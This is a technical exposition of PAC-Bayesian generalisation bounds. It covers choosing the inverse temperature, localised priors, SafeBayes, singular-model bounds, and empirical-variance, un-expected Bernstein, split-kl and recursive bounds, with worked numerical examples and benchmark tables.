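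If the gap between the two lowest risks in a finite class were known, the analyst could use the fast bound with K = 1/gap, but the slow bound would identify the best predictor with fewer observations. Every other predictor has an excess risk at least as large as the gap, so the predictor with the lowest empirical risk must be the best one once the bound on its excess risk falls below the gap. The slow bound √(2D/n) falls below the gap after 2D/gap² observations, and the fast bound 4KD/n after 4D/gap². For the coin with ε = 0.05, these are about 740 and 1,480 tosses. The fast bound becomes the smaller of the two only after 8D/gap² observations, when the slow bound already implies that the excess risk is zero. The fast bound is therefore useful in a finite class only when K is well below 1/gap, which requires predictors with nearly the same risk to have nearly the same losses.

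## Setting the prior and the inverse temperature

The fast bound uses λ = n/(2K) and the slow bound uses λ = √(2nD). An analyst must choose λ even without knowing whether the Bernstein condition holds, and wrongly choosing the fast value has different consequences from wrongly choosing the slow one. The prior also affects the bound, since a flat prior over d parameters adds about (d/2)·ln n to the complexity D.

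### The cost of a wrong λ

Suppose an analyst assumes the Bernstein condition with K = 5 and sets λ = n/(2K), but the condition fails. The slow bound still applies because it holds for any fixed λ, but its noise term λ/(2n) is now 1/(4K) = 0.05 however large the sample is. If D = 10 and the posterior does at least as well as θ* on a sample of a million observations, the slow bound is 0.0501 at this λ, compared with 0.0045 at the best λ. The analyst would report a bound of 4KD/n = 0.0002.

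Suppose the Bernstein condition holds with K = 5, but the analyst cautiously uses λ = √(2nD). The term D/λ in the fast derivation is then √(D/(2n)), which shrinks only at the rate 1/√n. With a million observations, the bound is 0.0023 instead of 0.0002.

This second mistake makes the predictor itself worse. If the risk rises quadratically around θ* in d dimensions and the prior is nearly constant there, a distribution proportional to exp(−λR) is close to a normal distribution around θ*. Its average excess risk is d/(2λ). For d = 10 and a million observations, this excess risk is 0.0011 with the cautious λ and 0.00005 with λ = n/10.

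Too large a λ often harms the guarantee more than the predictor. Since the bounds hold for every posterior, one λ can define the Gibbs posterior and another can appear in the bound. With M predictors and a uniform prior, the KL divergence is at most ln M, so the slow bound at a moderate λ also covers a Gibbs posterior defined with a much larger λ. As that larger λ tends to infinity, the Gibbs posterior becomes empirical risk minimisation, which has no λ to set. Grünwald and Mehta (2017), in *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian–Rademacher–Shtarkov–MDL Complexity*, note that empirical risk minimisation can reach optimal rates without knowledge of a suitable λ, whereas Bayesian and penalised methods need one.

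In their analysis, the right value of λ/n depends on the target excess risk s. For excess losses between −1/2 and 1/2, they set it to about s^(1−β)/(2K). With K = 2 and s = 0.01, this is 0.25 for β = 1, 0.025 for β = 1/2 and 0.0025 for β = 0. The table shows how the bound shrinks, with D held fixed, when λ grows at a rate suited to a different exponent.

| True exponent | λ of order √n | λ of order n^(2/3) | λ = n/(2K) |
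|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/3) | does not shrink |
| β = 1/2 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−2/3) | does not shrink |
| β = 1 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1) |

When β = 1, moderate errors in K matter much less. Overestimating K by a factor of three roughly triples the bound. If the true constant is twice the assumed K, the coefficient c on the excess risk in the fast derivation falls from about 3/4 to about 1/2 for large K. If the true constant is four times the assumed K, c is negative and the derivation gives no bound.

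A grid of λ values solves the problem for the slow bound, but it can't find the right λ for the fast one. The fast inequality has the form c·(R(ρ) − R(θ*)) ≤ r(ρ) − r(θ*) + D/λ, and c depends on the unknown K. For a fixed posterior, the right-hand side falls as λ grows, so minimising it over a grid would select the largest λ. The analyst needs a measurable quantity that gets worse when λ is too large.

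### Why a flat prior costs a logarithm

With a flat prior, the KL term in the bound comes from concentrating the posterior around θ*. When λ is of order n, the Gibbs posterior occupies a region whose width is of order 1/√n in each of d directions. A flat prior gives this region a mass of order n^(−d/2), so the KL term is about (d/2)·ln n, which is 46 for d = 10 and n = 10,000.

A prior that already concentrates near θ* would cost less. Data from a separate source, such as other users, can supply one. Catoni obtains the same benefit without extra data by using a prior that appears only in the proof. A prior must not depend on the sample, but it may depend on the unknown distribution of the data, so the following is a valid choice:

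π₀ proportional to π·exp(−λ₀R), with λ₀ smaller than λ.

This is a Gibbs distribution built from the true risk, and Catoni calls such priors localised. Nobody can compute π₀, but the proof needs only its divergence from the posterior. Write Z(λ) for the prior average of exp(−λ(R(θ) − R(θ*))). Then

KL(ρ‖π₀) = KL(ρ‖π) + λ₀·(R(ρ) − R(θ*)) + ln Z(λ₀).

For the Gibbs posterior with the original prior, the fast derivation, averaged over samples, gives

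c·λ·(average excess risk) ≤ −ln Z(λ).

Replacing π by π₀ in the proof changes this to

(c·λ − λ₀)·(average excess risk) ≤ ln Z(λ₀) − ln Z(λ).

When the risk is quadratic near θ*, −ln Z(λ) is about (d/2)·ln λ plus a constant that depends on the prior. The constant cancels in the difference, leaving (d/2)·ln(λ/λ₀). With λ₀ = λ/4 and d = 10, this is 6.9. The coefficient on the left also falls, from about 3λ/4 to λ/2 for large K, so the number to compare with 46 is 6.9 × 1.5, or about 10. The bound is then of order Kd/n, without the logarithm in the earlier bound for continuous parameters.

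Both calculations use the same Gibbs posterior, so the better rate requires no change to the method. The improvement does not contradict the lower bound for half-spaces, which contains a logarithm. The worst distribution in that bound may change with n, whereas the approximation to Z requires a fixed, smooth risk and a large enough λ₀.

To turn the idea into a bound that can be computed, Catoni replaces KL(ρ‖π₀) with the divergence from a Gibbs distribution built from the empirical risk. In the notation of the basic bound, his argument gives, on average over samples,

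R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + [λ/(8n) + KL(ρ‖ρ₀)/λ]/(1 − λ₀/λ),

where ρ₀ is the Gibbs posterior with inverse temperature λ₀. If ρ is ρ₀ itself, the divergence vanishes, and choosing λ = 2λ₀ leaves only λ₀/(2n) as the average gap between risk and empirical risk.

Localisation has a drawback in small samples, because it can increase the factor that multiplies the empirical risk. In two direct bounds that Catoni compares, it raises this factor from about 1.05 to 1.25 when λ is a tenth of the sample size. With 1,000 observations, a best risk of 20% and a dimension of 10 in his sense, one of his localised bounds guarantees only that the average risk is at most 37.3%. He advises trying the simplest bounds first and judging whether a sample is small by the ratio of examples to parameters.

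### The saving in Gaussian process regression

*Relative Information Gain and Gaussian Process Regression* (Flynn, 2025) works out the saving explicitly for squared loss. The prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, with covariances given by a kernel that measures the similarity of two inputs. The inputs are fixed, and each outcome is f*(x) plus independent noise ε whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ.

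Because f* is the true regression function, the excess loss of f at x is Δ² − 2εΔ, where Δ = f(x) − f*(x). With η = λ/n, this gives

E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ exp(−(η − 2σ²η²)·Δ²).

For η < 1/(2σ²) the excess risk absorbs the noise, as in the fast derivation, although the losses have no upper limit.

Let s₁, …, s_n be the eigenvalues of the matrix of covariances between the inputs. With the ordinary prior, the complexity is the information gain, which up to the scaling of η is

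½·Σ ln(1 + η·s_i).

With a localised prior at a smaller rate η₀, it becomes the relative information gain,

½·Σ ln((1 + η·s_i)/(1 + η₀·s_i)).

An eigenvalue of 10,000 contributes 4.6 to the first sum at η = 1 and 0.7 to the second with η₀ = 1/4. Ten such eigenvalues contribute 46 and 6.9, as in the ten-parameter example.

Flynn proves the bound in two steps. The first proves an inequality using a prior built from f*; this prior is valid but unknown. The second shows that, with high probability, the divergence from this prior is close enough to the divergence from the Gibbs posterior at η₀ that the Gibbs posterior can replace the prior in the bound, even though it depends on the sample. This second step doubles the ln(1/δ) term and reduces the denominator from η − 2σ²η² to η − 2σ²η² − η₀ − 2σ²η₀². For η = 1/(4σ²) and η₀ = η/4, the denominator falls by a factor of 2.3, which is less than the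 factor of 6.7 saved in the example.

The saving also improves the rate. If the kernel's eigenvalues shrink like i^(−p) with p > 1, Flynn's bound is of order n^(−p/(1+p)), which is the best possible. The ordinary information gain leads to extra logarithmic factors.

### Models with redundant parameters

Localisation removes ln n but leaves d/2, which can be far too large when many parameter values give the same predictions. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, Wang and Yang (2026) replace d/2 with the real log canonical threshold, written Λ here. This quantity comes from Sumio Watanabe's work on singular models, where the usual quadratic approximation to the risk fails.

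For small s, the parameters with excess risk at most s have prior mass of order s^Λ, up to logarithmic factors, where Λ is the threshold. In a regular model, these parameters form an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is of order √s, so Λ = d/2. For a singular example, let a and b be uniform on [0,1] with excess risk (ab)². The excess risk is small whenever either parameter is small, and the region where ab ≤ √s has area √s·(1 + ln(1/√s)). Therefore Λ = 1/2, whereas a regular model with two parameters has Λ = 1.

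Formally, −Λ is the pole closest to zero of the function that takes z to the prior average of (R(θ) − R(θ*))^z. In the example that average is 1/(2z + 1)², which has a double pole at −1/2. The order ν of the pole, here 2, also enters the bound. With ω = λ/n, the Gibbs posterior's average excess risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

2/((1 − ωL/2)·ωn) × [Λ·ln n − (ν − 1)·ln ln n + ln(2/δ) + C],

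where C does not depend on n. If ω = 1/L is an allowed value, the factor in front is 4L/n, so L plays the part of K in the earlier fast bound. The theorem requires ω to be less than both 2/L and 1/(2b), where L and b come from a Bernstein-type assumption:

E[exp(ω(X − E[X]))] ≤ exp(ω²·L·E[X]/2) whenever |ω| ≤ 1/(2b).

Letting ω go to zero shows that the variance of X is at most L times its mean. The assumption also covers unbounded losses with light enough tails. For squared loss with a true regression function, predictions between −B and B, and noise parameter σ, Wang and Yang obtain L = 32B² + 4σ². With B = 1/2 and σ = 0.1, L is about 8, whereas the direct calculation for bounded outcomes gave K = 1.04.

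For logistic loss, they verify the assumption only locally. The logistic loss of a score f(x) for a label y = ±1 is ln(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), and the best score is the log-odds of the label. With bounded scores and label probabilities between τ and 1 − τ, they show that the assumption holds with L = 8/(τ(1 − τ)) for predictors in a neighbourhood of the best one. The theorem, however, assumes it with the same constants for every parameter, including those far from the best.

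The Bernstein condition itself extends to all bounded scores. If the scores stay within the range of log-odds that τ allows, the logistic loss is 1-Lipschitz and τ(1 − τ)-strongly convex in the score, so the earlier argument gives K = 2/(τ(1 − τ)) for every such predictor. Because the excess loss is also bounded, a moment condition like theirs follows with somewhat larger constants. K grows exponentially with the limit on the scores.

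The constants are large even in the local version. For τ = 0.1, L is 89 and the factor 4L/n is 0.036 at n = 10,000. A regular model with ten parameters has Λ·ln n = 46, so this term alone contributes 1.6 to the bound. That is more than twice the loss from always predicting a probability of one half, which is ln 2, or 0.69.

Wang and Yang apply the theorem to matrix completion, where the task is to fill in a partly observed matrix of rank k. Their model writes the matrix as a product of two factors with inner dimension H, which is larger than k. For a matrix with d₁ rows and d₂ columns, and H ≤ d₁ − d₂ + k, the threshold is

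Λ = (H·d₂ − H·k + d₁·k)/2.

With 1,000 rows, 20 columns, H = 10 and k = 2, Λ is 1,090, while half the number of parameters is 5,100. But the bound on the term that does not depend on n is of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm, and H²(d₁ + d₂) alone is 102,000. At a million observations, Λ·ln n is only about 15,000. Unless the hidden constant is very small, the bound gives little information about samples of that size.

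For neural networks with ReLU activations, Λ is at most half the number of free parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function, however large the fitted network is. The size of that smallest network is unknown, so an analyst cannot evaluate Λ from the data.

The ln n factor in these bounds is avoidable, at least for losses in [0,1] and on average over samples. In a singular model, −ln Z(λ) grows like Λ·ln λ, so the localised argument gives Λ·ln(λ/λ₀) and a bound of order KΛ/n. Catoni assumes that λ times the average excess risk under exp(−λR) approaches a constant. This constant is d/2 in his example of smooth problems, but it can also be Λ.

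### Catoni's relative bounds

In classification, the disagreement between predictors is measurable and shows when λ is too large. Let u(θ, θ′) be the share of the sample on which exactly one of the two rules errs, and average it over draws when either argument is a distribution. Catoni first compares a posterior with the localised prior π₀ instead of with θ*. When λ is small compared with n, his inequality is approximately

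R(ρ) − R(π₀) ≤ r(ρ) − r(π₀) + (λ/(2n))·u(ρ, π₀) + (KL(ρ‖π₀) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

It holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every posterior. The slow relative bound has the same form with 1 in place of u, so for rules that disagree on 2% of messages the noise term is fifty times smaller. (The exact version has hyperbolic functions of λ/n.)

Three quantities on the right still involve the unknown π₀. Catoni removes them with the identity

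KL(ρ‖π₀) = λ₀·(R(ρ) − R(π₀)) + KL(ρ‖π) − KL(π₀‖π).

The first term on the right moves to the left-hand side of the bound. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then limits everything else that involves π₀ by its worst case over all distributions. With ρ_λ for the Gibbs posterior at λ, the result is

(λ − λ₀)·(R(ρ) − R(π₀)) ≤ KL(ρ‖ρ_λ) + ln E_{ρ_λ}[exp((λ²/(2n))·u(ρ, θ))] + ln(1/δ).

The sample now determines the whole right-hand side. Suppose that n = 10,000, λ = 1,000, λ₀ = 500, δ = 5% and ρ = ρ_λ, and that every rule θ has an average disagreement of 1% with draws from ρ. The three terms are then 0, 0.5 and 3.0, so the posterior's risk is at most 0.7 percentage points above that of π₀.

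This right-hand side is never negative, so it cannot show that the posterior has lower risk than π₀. Catoni applies the inequality twice, with different inverse temperatures, to get a version that is also lower when the posterior fits the sample better than a Gibbs posterior at a lower λ. This version can be negative, in which case R(ρ) ≤ R(π₀). The largest λ₀ for which this happens measures the quality of ρ. Catoni calls 1/λ₀ the effective temperature when the two risks are equal.

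His estimator searches a grid of powers of 2 below n, which has 14 values for n = 10,000. For each γ on the grid, it takes the Gibbs posterior with inverse temperature γ/2 and finds the largest λ₀ on the grid that the bound certifies. It then selects the γ with the largest certified λ₀. With a small γ, the bound can certify only a small λ₀, but a large γ makes the disagreement term, of order uγ²/n, too big unless the good classifiers make nearly the same errors, as the margin condition ensures.

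The search therefore doesn't need κ = 1/β, the constant K or the dimension. Let d now stand for the limiting constant in Catoni's assumption on the risk. Under the margin condition with κ = 1, the selected posterior has an excess risk of at most a constant times

(K·d/n)·[1 + (B/d)·ln((ln n)/δ)]²

for large enough n, where B is another universal constant. For κ > 1 the rate is (d/n)^(κ/(2κ−1)), again up to a factor that involves ln ln n. Catoni does not give numerical values for the universal constants or for the sample size at which the result begins to apply.

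The selection rule is valid without the margin condition, which affects only the rate. The rule certifies that R(ρ) ≤ R(π₀), but R(π₀) is unknown. An analyst can therefore tell which posterior has the best certificate, but must know d to turn λ₀ into a number for the excess risk.

The same tools limit the divergence from the localised prior itself. For λ₀ < λ and small λ/n, Catoni's bound is approximately

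KL(ρ‖π₀) ≤ [KL(ρ‖ρ₀) + (λ₀/λ)·ln(1/δ) + ln E_{ρ₀}[exp((λ₀λ/(2n))·u(ρ, θ))]]/(1 − λ₀/λ),

where ρ₀ is again the Gibbs posterior at λ₀. For ρ = ρ₀, λ₀ = 1,000, λ = 2,000, n = 10,000 and a disagreement of 1%, the divergence is at most about 5.

This bound is useful for choosing between models, such as a small spam filter and a larger one that contains it. Effective temperature is unsuitable there, because a single π₀ over nested models does not approach the best risk at the right rate. Catoni instead compares two posteriors directly, each with its own localised prior:

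R(ρ₂) − R(ρ₁) ≤ r(ρ₂) − r(ρ₁) + (λ/(2n))·u(ρ₁, ρ₂) + (KL₁ + KL₂ + ln(1/δ))/λ.

KL₁ and KL₂ are the divergences from the two localised priors, and the previous bound replaces them with measurable quantities. Suppose that the two divergences and ln(1/δ) add up to 13, the posteriors disagree on 2% of messages, and ρ₂ makes 0.5 percentage points fewer errors on the sample. At the best λ, the last two terms add up to 0.72 points for 10,000 messages, so the comparison is undecided. For 100,000 messages they add up to 0.23 points, so ρ₂ is better. With 1 in place of u, they would add up to 1.6 points even for 100,000 messages. Catoni states that a selection scheme based on such comparisons gives slightly stronger results than effective temperature but requires a more complex algorithm.

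### SafeBayes

SafeBayes, which Peter Grünwald introduced in 2012, chooses λ by testing predictions in sequence. It works with the learning rate η = λ/n, so that a posterior based on i observations has inverse temperature ηi. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), by Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen, sets out the algorithm:

1. Fix a grid of learning rates, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.
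2. For each η and each i from 1 to n, compute the Gibbs posterior from the first i − 1 observations and record its average loss on observation i.
3. Add up these losses for each η and choose the η with the smallest total, or the largest such η if there is a tie.

For losses in [0,1], the grid should extend down to about 1/√n in case only the slow rate is attainable. With n = 10,000, halving from 1 to 1/128 gives eight values, so the algorithm computes 80,000 posteriors, 10,000 for each value.

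The original motive was a failure of ordinary Bayesian inference, which corresponds to η = 1 with the negative log-likelihood as the loss. If the model does not contain the true density, the central condition may hold only for a smaller η, and too large an η can then damage the posterior. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) reports Grünwald and van Ommen's claim that a small enough η can repair certain biases from a wrong model. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) extends the algorithm to generalised linear models and shows a lasso regression with 200 observations in which η is 0.5.

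For bounded losses, the fast derivation yields a guarantee. Each posterior in the sequence depends only on earlier observations, so the next one is fresh test data for it. Let A(η) be the average excess risk of the n posteriors for a given η, and let the grid have m values. Suppose the Bernstein condition holds with β = 1 and K ≥ 1/2. Applying the exponential-moment bound one observation at a time, in both directions and for every η on the grid, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the selected η̂ satisfies

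A(η̂) ≤ 3·min A(η) + 8K·ln(2m/δ)/n.

With m = 8, K = 1.25, δ = 5% and n = 10,000, the last term is 0.6 percentage points. The algorithm does not use K. If the condition fails, Hoeffding's inequality for sequences gives A(η̂) ≤ min A(η) + √(2·ln(2m/δ)/n), where the last term is 3.4 percentage points for the same m, δ and n.

Both guarantees apply to the average of all n posteriors, including the early ones, and not specifically to the last. If the posterior after i observations has an excess risk of order Kd/i, the average excess risk is of order (Kd·ln n)/n, which reintroduces the logarithm that localisation removed. An analyst can avoid this by computing the m posteriors on half of the sample and comparing them on the other half. The guarantee then has the same form, with n/2 in place of n, but it applies to a single posterior, and the method computes m posteriors instead of mn.

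## Measuring the variance instead of assuming it

Some bounds hold for every data distribution and still become tighter when the losses vary little. They contain a mean or variance computed from the sample, so an analyst can evaluate them without knowing K or β. Catoni's adaptive estimator works this way, since it measures how often classifiers disagree. The bounds below are simpler to evaluate, but most of them limit the risk itself or its difference from the risk of a known reference predictor, not the excess risk relative to θ*.

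### First-order bounds

A loss in [0,1] has a variance no larger than its mean, so a low error rate on the sample is evidence of low noise. First-order bounds use this fact. The standard one is the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality of Matthias Seeger and Andreas Maurer. For two error rates q and p, let

kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the KL divergence between two coins with those biases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies kl(r(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ D/n, where D includes an extra ln(2√n). A computer can find the largest R(ρ) that satisfies the inequality. David McAllester's relaxation shows how that value behaves:

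R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + √(2r(ρ)D/n) + 2D/n.

The square root is larger than the last term when r(ρ) exceeds 2D/n. For 10,000 messages and a complexity of 10 before the extra logarithm, D is 15.3 and this threshold is an error rate of 0.3%. If the posterior makes no errors on the sample, the kl inequality adds 0.15 percentage points to the empirical risk. At an error rate of 20%, it adds 2.3 points, and the basic bound with the best λ adds 2.2.

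Like the relative deviation bounds, this one is fast only when the empirical risk is close to zero, so noisy labels make it slow. It is also slow for neural networks that fit their training data perfectly, because a PAC-Bayesian bound for continuous weights needs a posterior spread around the trained weights, and some of the networks in that posterior make errors. *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality* (Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj, 2019) cites network experiments with 150,000 observations in which r(ρ) was about 0.03. The factor √r(ρ) is then about 0.17, which is far from negligible. The KL divergence in those experiments also grew with n, so the square-root term shrank more slowly than 1/√n.

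### Using the sample variance

A graded loss can have a high mean and a small variance. Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil treat this case for a single predictor in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009). If v is the sample variance of the loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ

R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + √(2v·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The logarithms contain a 2 because the variance has to be estimated as well as the mean, and Seldin describes the resulting increase in the bound as relatively small. With 10,000 observations, δ = 5% and a loss whose standard deviation is 0.05, the bound adds 0.2 percentage points to the empirical risk, compared with 1.2 for Hoeffding's inequality.

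Tolstikhin and Seldin (2013), in *PAC-Bayes-Empirical-Bernstein Inequality*, extend the idea to posteriors in two steps. They first bound the true variance of the loss, averaged over the posterior. Their starting point is an exponential-moment inequality for the sample variance, to which they apply the usual argument with the prior and the KL divergence. Let v(ρ) be the posterior average of the sample variances. With high probability, the average true variance is at most

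W = v(ρ) + (1 + c)·√(v(ρ)·D/(2(n − 1))) + 2cD/(n − 1).

They then substitute W, or 1/4 if that is smaller, into a bound that requires the variance:

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + (1 + c)·√((e − 2)·W·D/n).

The constant c > 1 is the spacing of a grid of λ values, and D includes a small term for searching the grid. If the losses hardly vary, W and the amount added to r(ρ) are both of order D/n. Suppose n = 10,000, the KL divergence is 7, δ = 5%, c = 1.15, and the loss has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The bound then adds 0.6 percentage points, while the kl inequality adds 2.3. In this example W is 0.0085 and v(ρ) is only 0.0025, so most of W comes from uncertainty about the variance.

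Tolstikhin and Seldin compare the square-root terms and conclude that their bound can be tighter than the kl inequality when v(ρ) is below about 0.7·r(ρ). This condition is hard to meet at low error rates under the 0–1 loss, because the variance is R(1 − R), where R is the error rate. At an error rate of 20%, for example, the variance is 80% of the mean.

They therefore tested the bound on regression with the absolute loss. The prior was uniform on a ball of linear predictors with radius 0.5, and the posterior was uniform on a smaller ball inside it with radius 0.05, so the KL divergence was d·ln 10 for d inputs. On 6,497 wine-quality records with a test loss of 0.106, the empirical Bernstein bound was 0.162 and the kl bound was 0.175. On 5,875 records of Parkinson's patients with a test loss of 0.188, the bounds were 0.250 and 0.266 respectively. On 1,030 records of concrete strength, the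 kl bound was tighter, at 0.242 against 0.264 for the empirical Bernstein bound, because the terms of order D/n are large in small samples. In simulations where a linear class could not fit a curved relationship, so that the loss was high but steady, the empirical Bernstein bound became tighter than the kl bound at about 1,000 observations.

*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (2023) gives a much simpler proof of the same inequality, up to constants. It derives the inequality by relaxing a tighter one that has no closed form.

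### Subtracting a reference predictor

For classifiers, the way to a small variance is to subtract the losses of another classifier, as with the two spam filters. The bound must then work with variables between −1 and 1 and take their variance from the sample. Mhammedi and colleagues prove an inequality suited to this purpose. For any variable X with values of at most 1 and any η between 0 and 1,

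E[exp(η·(E[X] − X) − a(η)·X²)] ≤ 1, where a(η) = −ln(1 − η) − η.

For small η, a(η) is about η²/2. Bernstein's inequality has E[X²] in place of X², and the name "un-expected Bernstein" refers to the missing expectation. The proof is short. Every X ≤ 1 satisfies

exp(−ηX − a(η)·X²) ≤ 1 − ηX,

with equality at X = 1. Taking expectations and using 1 − ηE[X] ≤ exp(−ηE[X]) gives the result. Mhammedi and colleagues also show that no smaller a(η) works for all such variables.

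Now let θ₀ be a reference predictor fixed before seeing the data, such as the filter already in service, and let X be the loss of θ minus the loss of θ₀. The remaining steps are those of the fast derivation with λ = ηn. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

R(ρ) − R(θ₀) ≤ r(ρ) − r(θ₀) + (a(η)/η)·V + D/(ηn),

where V is the mean square of X on the sample, averaged over the posterior. For 0–1 loss, V is simply the observed share of messages on which exactly one of the two filters errs. With D = 10, n = 10,000 and V = 2%, the last two terms add up to 0.8 percentage points, including the cost of choosing η from a grid of five powers of 1/2. The slow relative bound adds 4.5 points.

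This helps when deciding whether to replace an existing filter. When there is no existing filter, Mhammedi and colleagues make references from the data. They split the sample in half, fit a predictor to each half, and use each predictor as the reference on the other half. The posteriors based on each half, π₁ and π₂, serve as priors in the same crosswise way. Priors built from part of the data are known as informed priors. Up to the coarseness of the grid and terms of order C/n, the result is

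R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + √(2V·C/n) + √(2V′·ln(m/δ)/n),

where C = KL(ρ‖π₁) + KL(ρ‖π₂) + 2·ln(m/δ) and m is the number of grid values. V now compares each draw from ρ with the reference from the other half. V′ is the mean squared loss of the references on the halves they were not fitted to, which for 0–1 loss is their error rate.

The complexity appears only next to V, which is small if the predictor fitted to half the data errs on nearly the same messages as the final one. The term with V′ remains because the bound certifies an error rate instead of a difference. At an error rate of 20%, with n = 10,000, m = 5 and δ = 5%, this term is 1.4 percentage points, however rich the class is.

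### What the Bernstein condition adds to a measured variance

If the Bernstein condition holds, V shrinks without any action by the analyst. Take β = 1 and let s and s₁ be the excess risks of a predictor and a reference. The squared difference of their losses is at most twice the sum of their squared excess losses relative to θ*, so its mean is at most 2K·(s + s₁). Substituting this for V gives

√(4K·(s + s₁)·C/n) ≤ s + s₁ + KC/n.

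Mhammedi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for every exponent β. The part of their bound that contains V is at most an unspecified constant times the sum of the excess risks of the posterior and the two references, (C/n)^(1/(2−β)), and C/n. The method does not use K or β. The overall rate is fast only if the three excess risks are also small. Under the Bernstein condition, they are small when the references are chosen by empirical risk minimisation and the posterior is a suitable Gibbs posterior.

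A small V does not show that the condition holds. Consider a fair coin and the constant predictions 0 and 1, and suppose we select the prediction with fewer errors on each half of the sample. If the two selections differ, the final prediction disagrees with one reference on half of the sample, so V = 1/2 and the bound has a slow rate. If they are the same, V is zero. The bound is valid in both cases because it limits R(ρ), which is one half for either prediction. It does not show how ρ compares with a predictor that was not selected on either half.

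### Classification experiments

In their simulations, Mhammedi and colleagues drew inputs with 10 or 50 dimensions, labelled them with a linear rule, and flipped 10% of the positive labels to negative. The margin in this design is at least 0.8, so the Bernstein condition holds with K = 1.25. They fitted regularised logistic regression and centred a normal posterior on the fitted weights. For sample sizes from 800 to 8,000, their bound was tighter than the kl bound and two others, except in the smallest samples.

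They ran the same comparison on eight datasets from UCI, a public repository of test problems. The table combines results from the paper's main text and an appendix, where they also used informed priors with the kl bound.

| Dataset | n | Test error | Un-expected Bernstein | kl, fixed prior | kl, informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 244 | 0.272 | 0.521 | 0.411 | 0.459 |
| Breast cancer | 560 | 0.068 | 0.185 | 0.159 | 0.164 |
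| Tic-tac-toe | 766 | 0.046 | 0.191 | 0.216 | 0.152 |
| Banknote | 1,098 | 0.058 | 0.125 | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Chess endgame | 2,556 | 0.044 | 0.108 | 0.165 | 0.102 |
| Spambase | 3,680 | 0.173 | 0.293 | 0.312 | 0.284 |
| Mushroom | 6,500 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.055 | 0.016 |
| Adult | 24,130 | 0.168 | 0.195 | 0.234 | 0.198 |

The un-expected Bernstein bound is tighter than the kl bound with a fixed prior on six of the eight datasets, but tighter than the kl bound with informed priors on only one, the largest. Most of the improvement in the main comparison therefore comes from the informed priors, not from measuring the variance. Mhammedi and colleagues expect that updating the references after each observation, which their theorem allows, would tighten the bound further, but they did not test this because of the computation required.

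### Splitting the excess loss

The kl inequality is almost exact for variables that take two values, but a classifier's excess loss X takes three (−1, 0 and 1). Applying the inequality requires rescaling X to (X + 1)/2. If a filter agrees with its reference on every message, the rescaled variable is always one half, and the inequality gives the same bound as for a fair coin, which is as wide as the slow-rate bound. Bernstein-type inequalities are tighter when X is often zero, but they are loose when X is nearly binary.

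Wu and Seldin (2022), in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, avoid both problems by writing X as the difference of two binary variables. One is 1 when only θ errs and the other is 1 when only the reference errs. Let p and q be the shares of the sample on which these events occur, averaged over the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

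R(ρ) − R(θ₀) ≤ kl⁺(p) − kl⁻(q).

Here kl⁺(p) is the largest rate z with kl(p‖z) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4√n/δ))/n, and kl⁻(q) is the smallest rate z that satisfies the same inequality with q in place of p.

Suppose that, out of 10,000 messages, only the first filter errs on 1% and only the second errs on another 1%, the KL divergence is 7 and δ = 5%. The rescaled kl inequality gives 5.5 percentage points, split-kl gives 1.1 and the un-expected Bernstein bound gives 0.8. Split-kl is looser than the un-expected Bernstein bound here because it allows for the worst case in both rates at once and includes the term ln(4√n). A similar logarithm is unnecessary for a single predictor, but Wu and Seldin describe removing it from PAC-Bayesian bounds as a long-standing open question.

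In Wu and Seldin's simulations, which used 100 observations of a single three-valued variable, split-kl was close to the best inequality almost everywhere. It was clearly the tightest when about 60% of all values were zero and 99% of the non-zero values were +1. The empirical Bernstein inequality was the weakest of the four in most settings. Split-kl largely lost its advantage in PAC-Bayesian experiments, where it performed about as well as the un-expected Bernstein and plain kl bounds for linear classifiers with informed priors. Wu and Seldin's explanation is that informed priors make the KL divergence so small that a fast and a slow rate differ little, which also fits the UCI results above. The reference needs no extra data in this setting, since the half of the data that trains the prior can train the reference too.

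### Recursive bounds

Building a prior from half the data has a price, because only the other half then counts in the denominator of the bound. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* removes much of this cost by treating each prior as an earlier posterior with a risk that also needs a bound. Divide the sample into T parts and let ρ₁, …, ρ_T be successive posteriors, where ρ_t depends only on the first t parts and uses ρ_{t−1} as its prior. For a number γ between 0 and 1,

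R(ρ_t) = [R(ρ_t) − γ·R(ρ_{t−1})] + γ·R(ρ_{t−1}).

The bracket is a scaled form of excess risk. The same decomposition applies to R(ρ_{t−1}), and so on down to ρ₁. To estimate the bracket, the procedure draws a predictor from ρ_{t−1} for each observation and subtracts γ times its loss from the current predictor's loss. The difference is −γ, 0, 1 − γ or 1. A version of split-kl for any finite number of values represents this difference as a sum of binary variables and bounds each one.

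The bracket can be evaluated on all parts from t onwards, including part t, on which ρ_t was trained. The bound on R(ρ₁) can use the whole sample, because ρ₁ is an ordinary posterior relative to the original fixed prior. With γ = 1/2, this bound has a weight of only 1/2^(T−1) in the final bound, so a very loose first bound does little harm when T is large.

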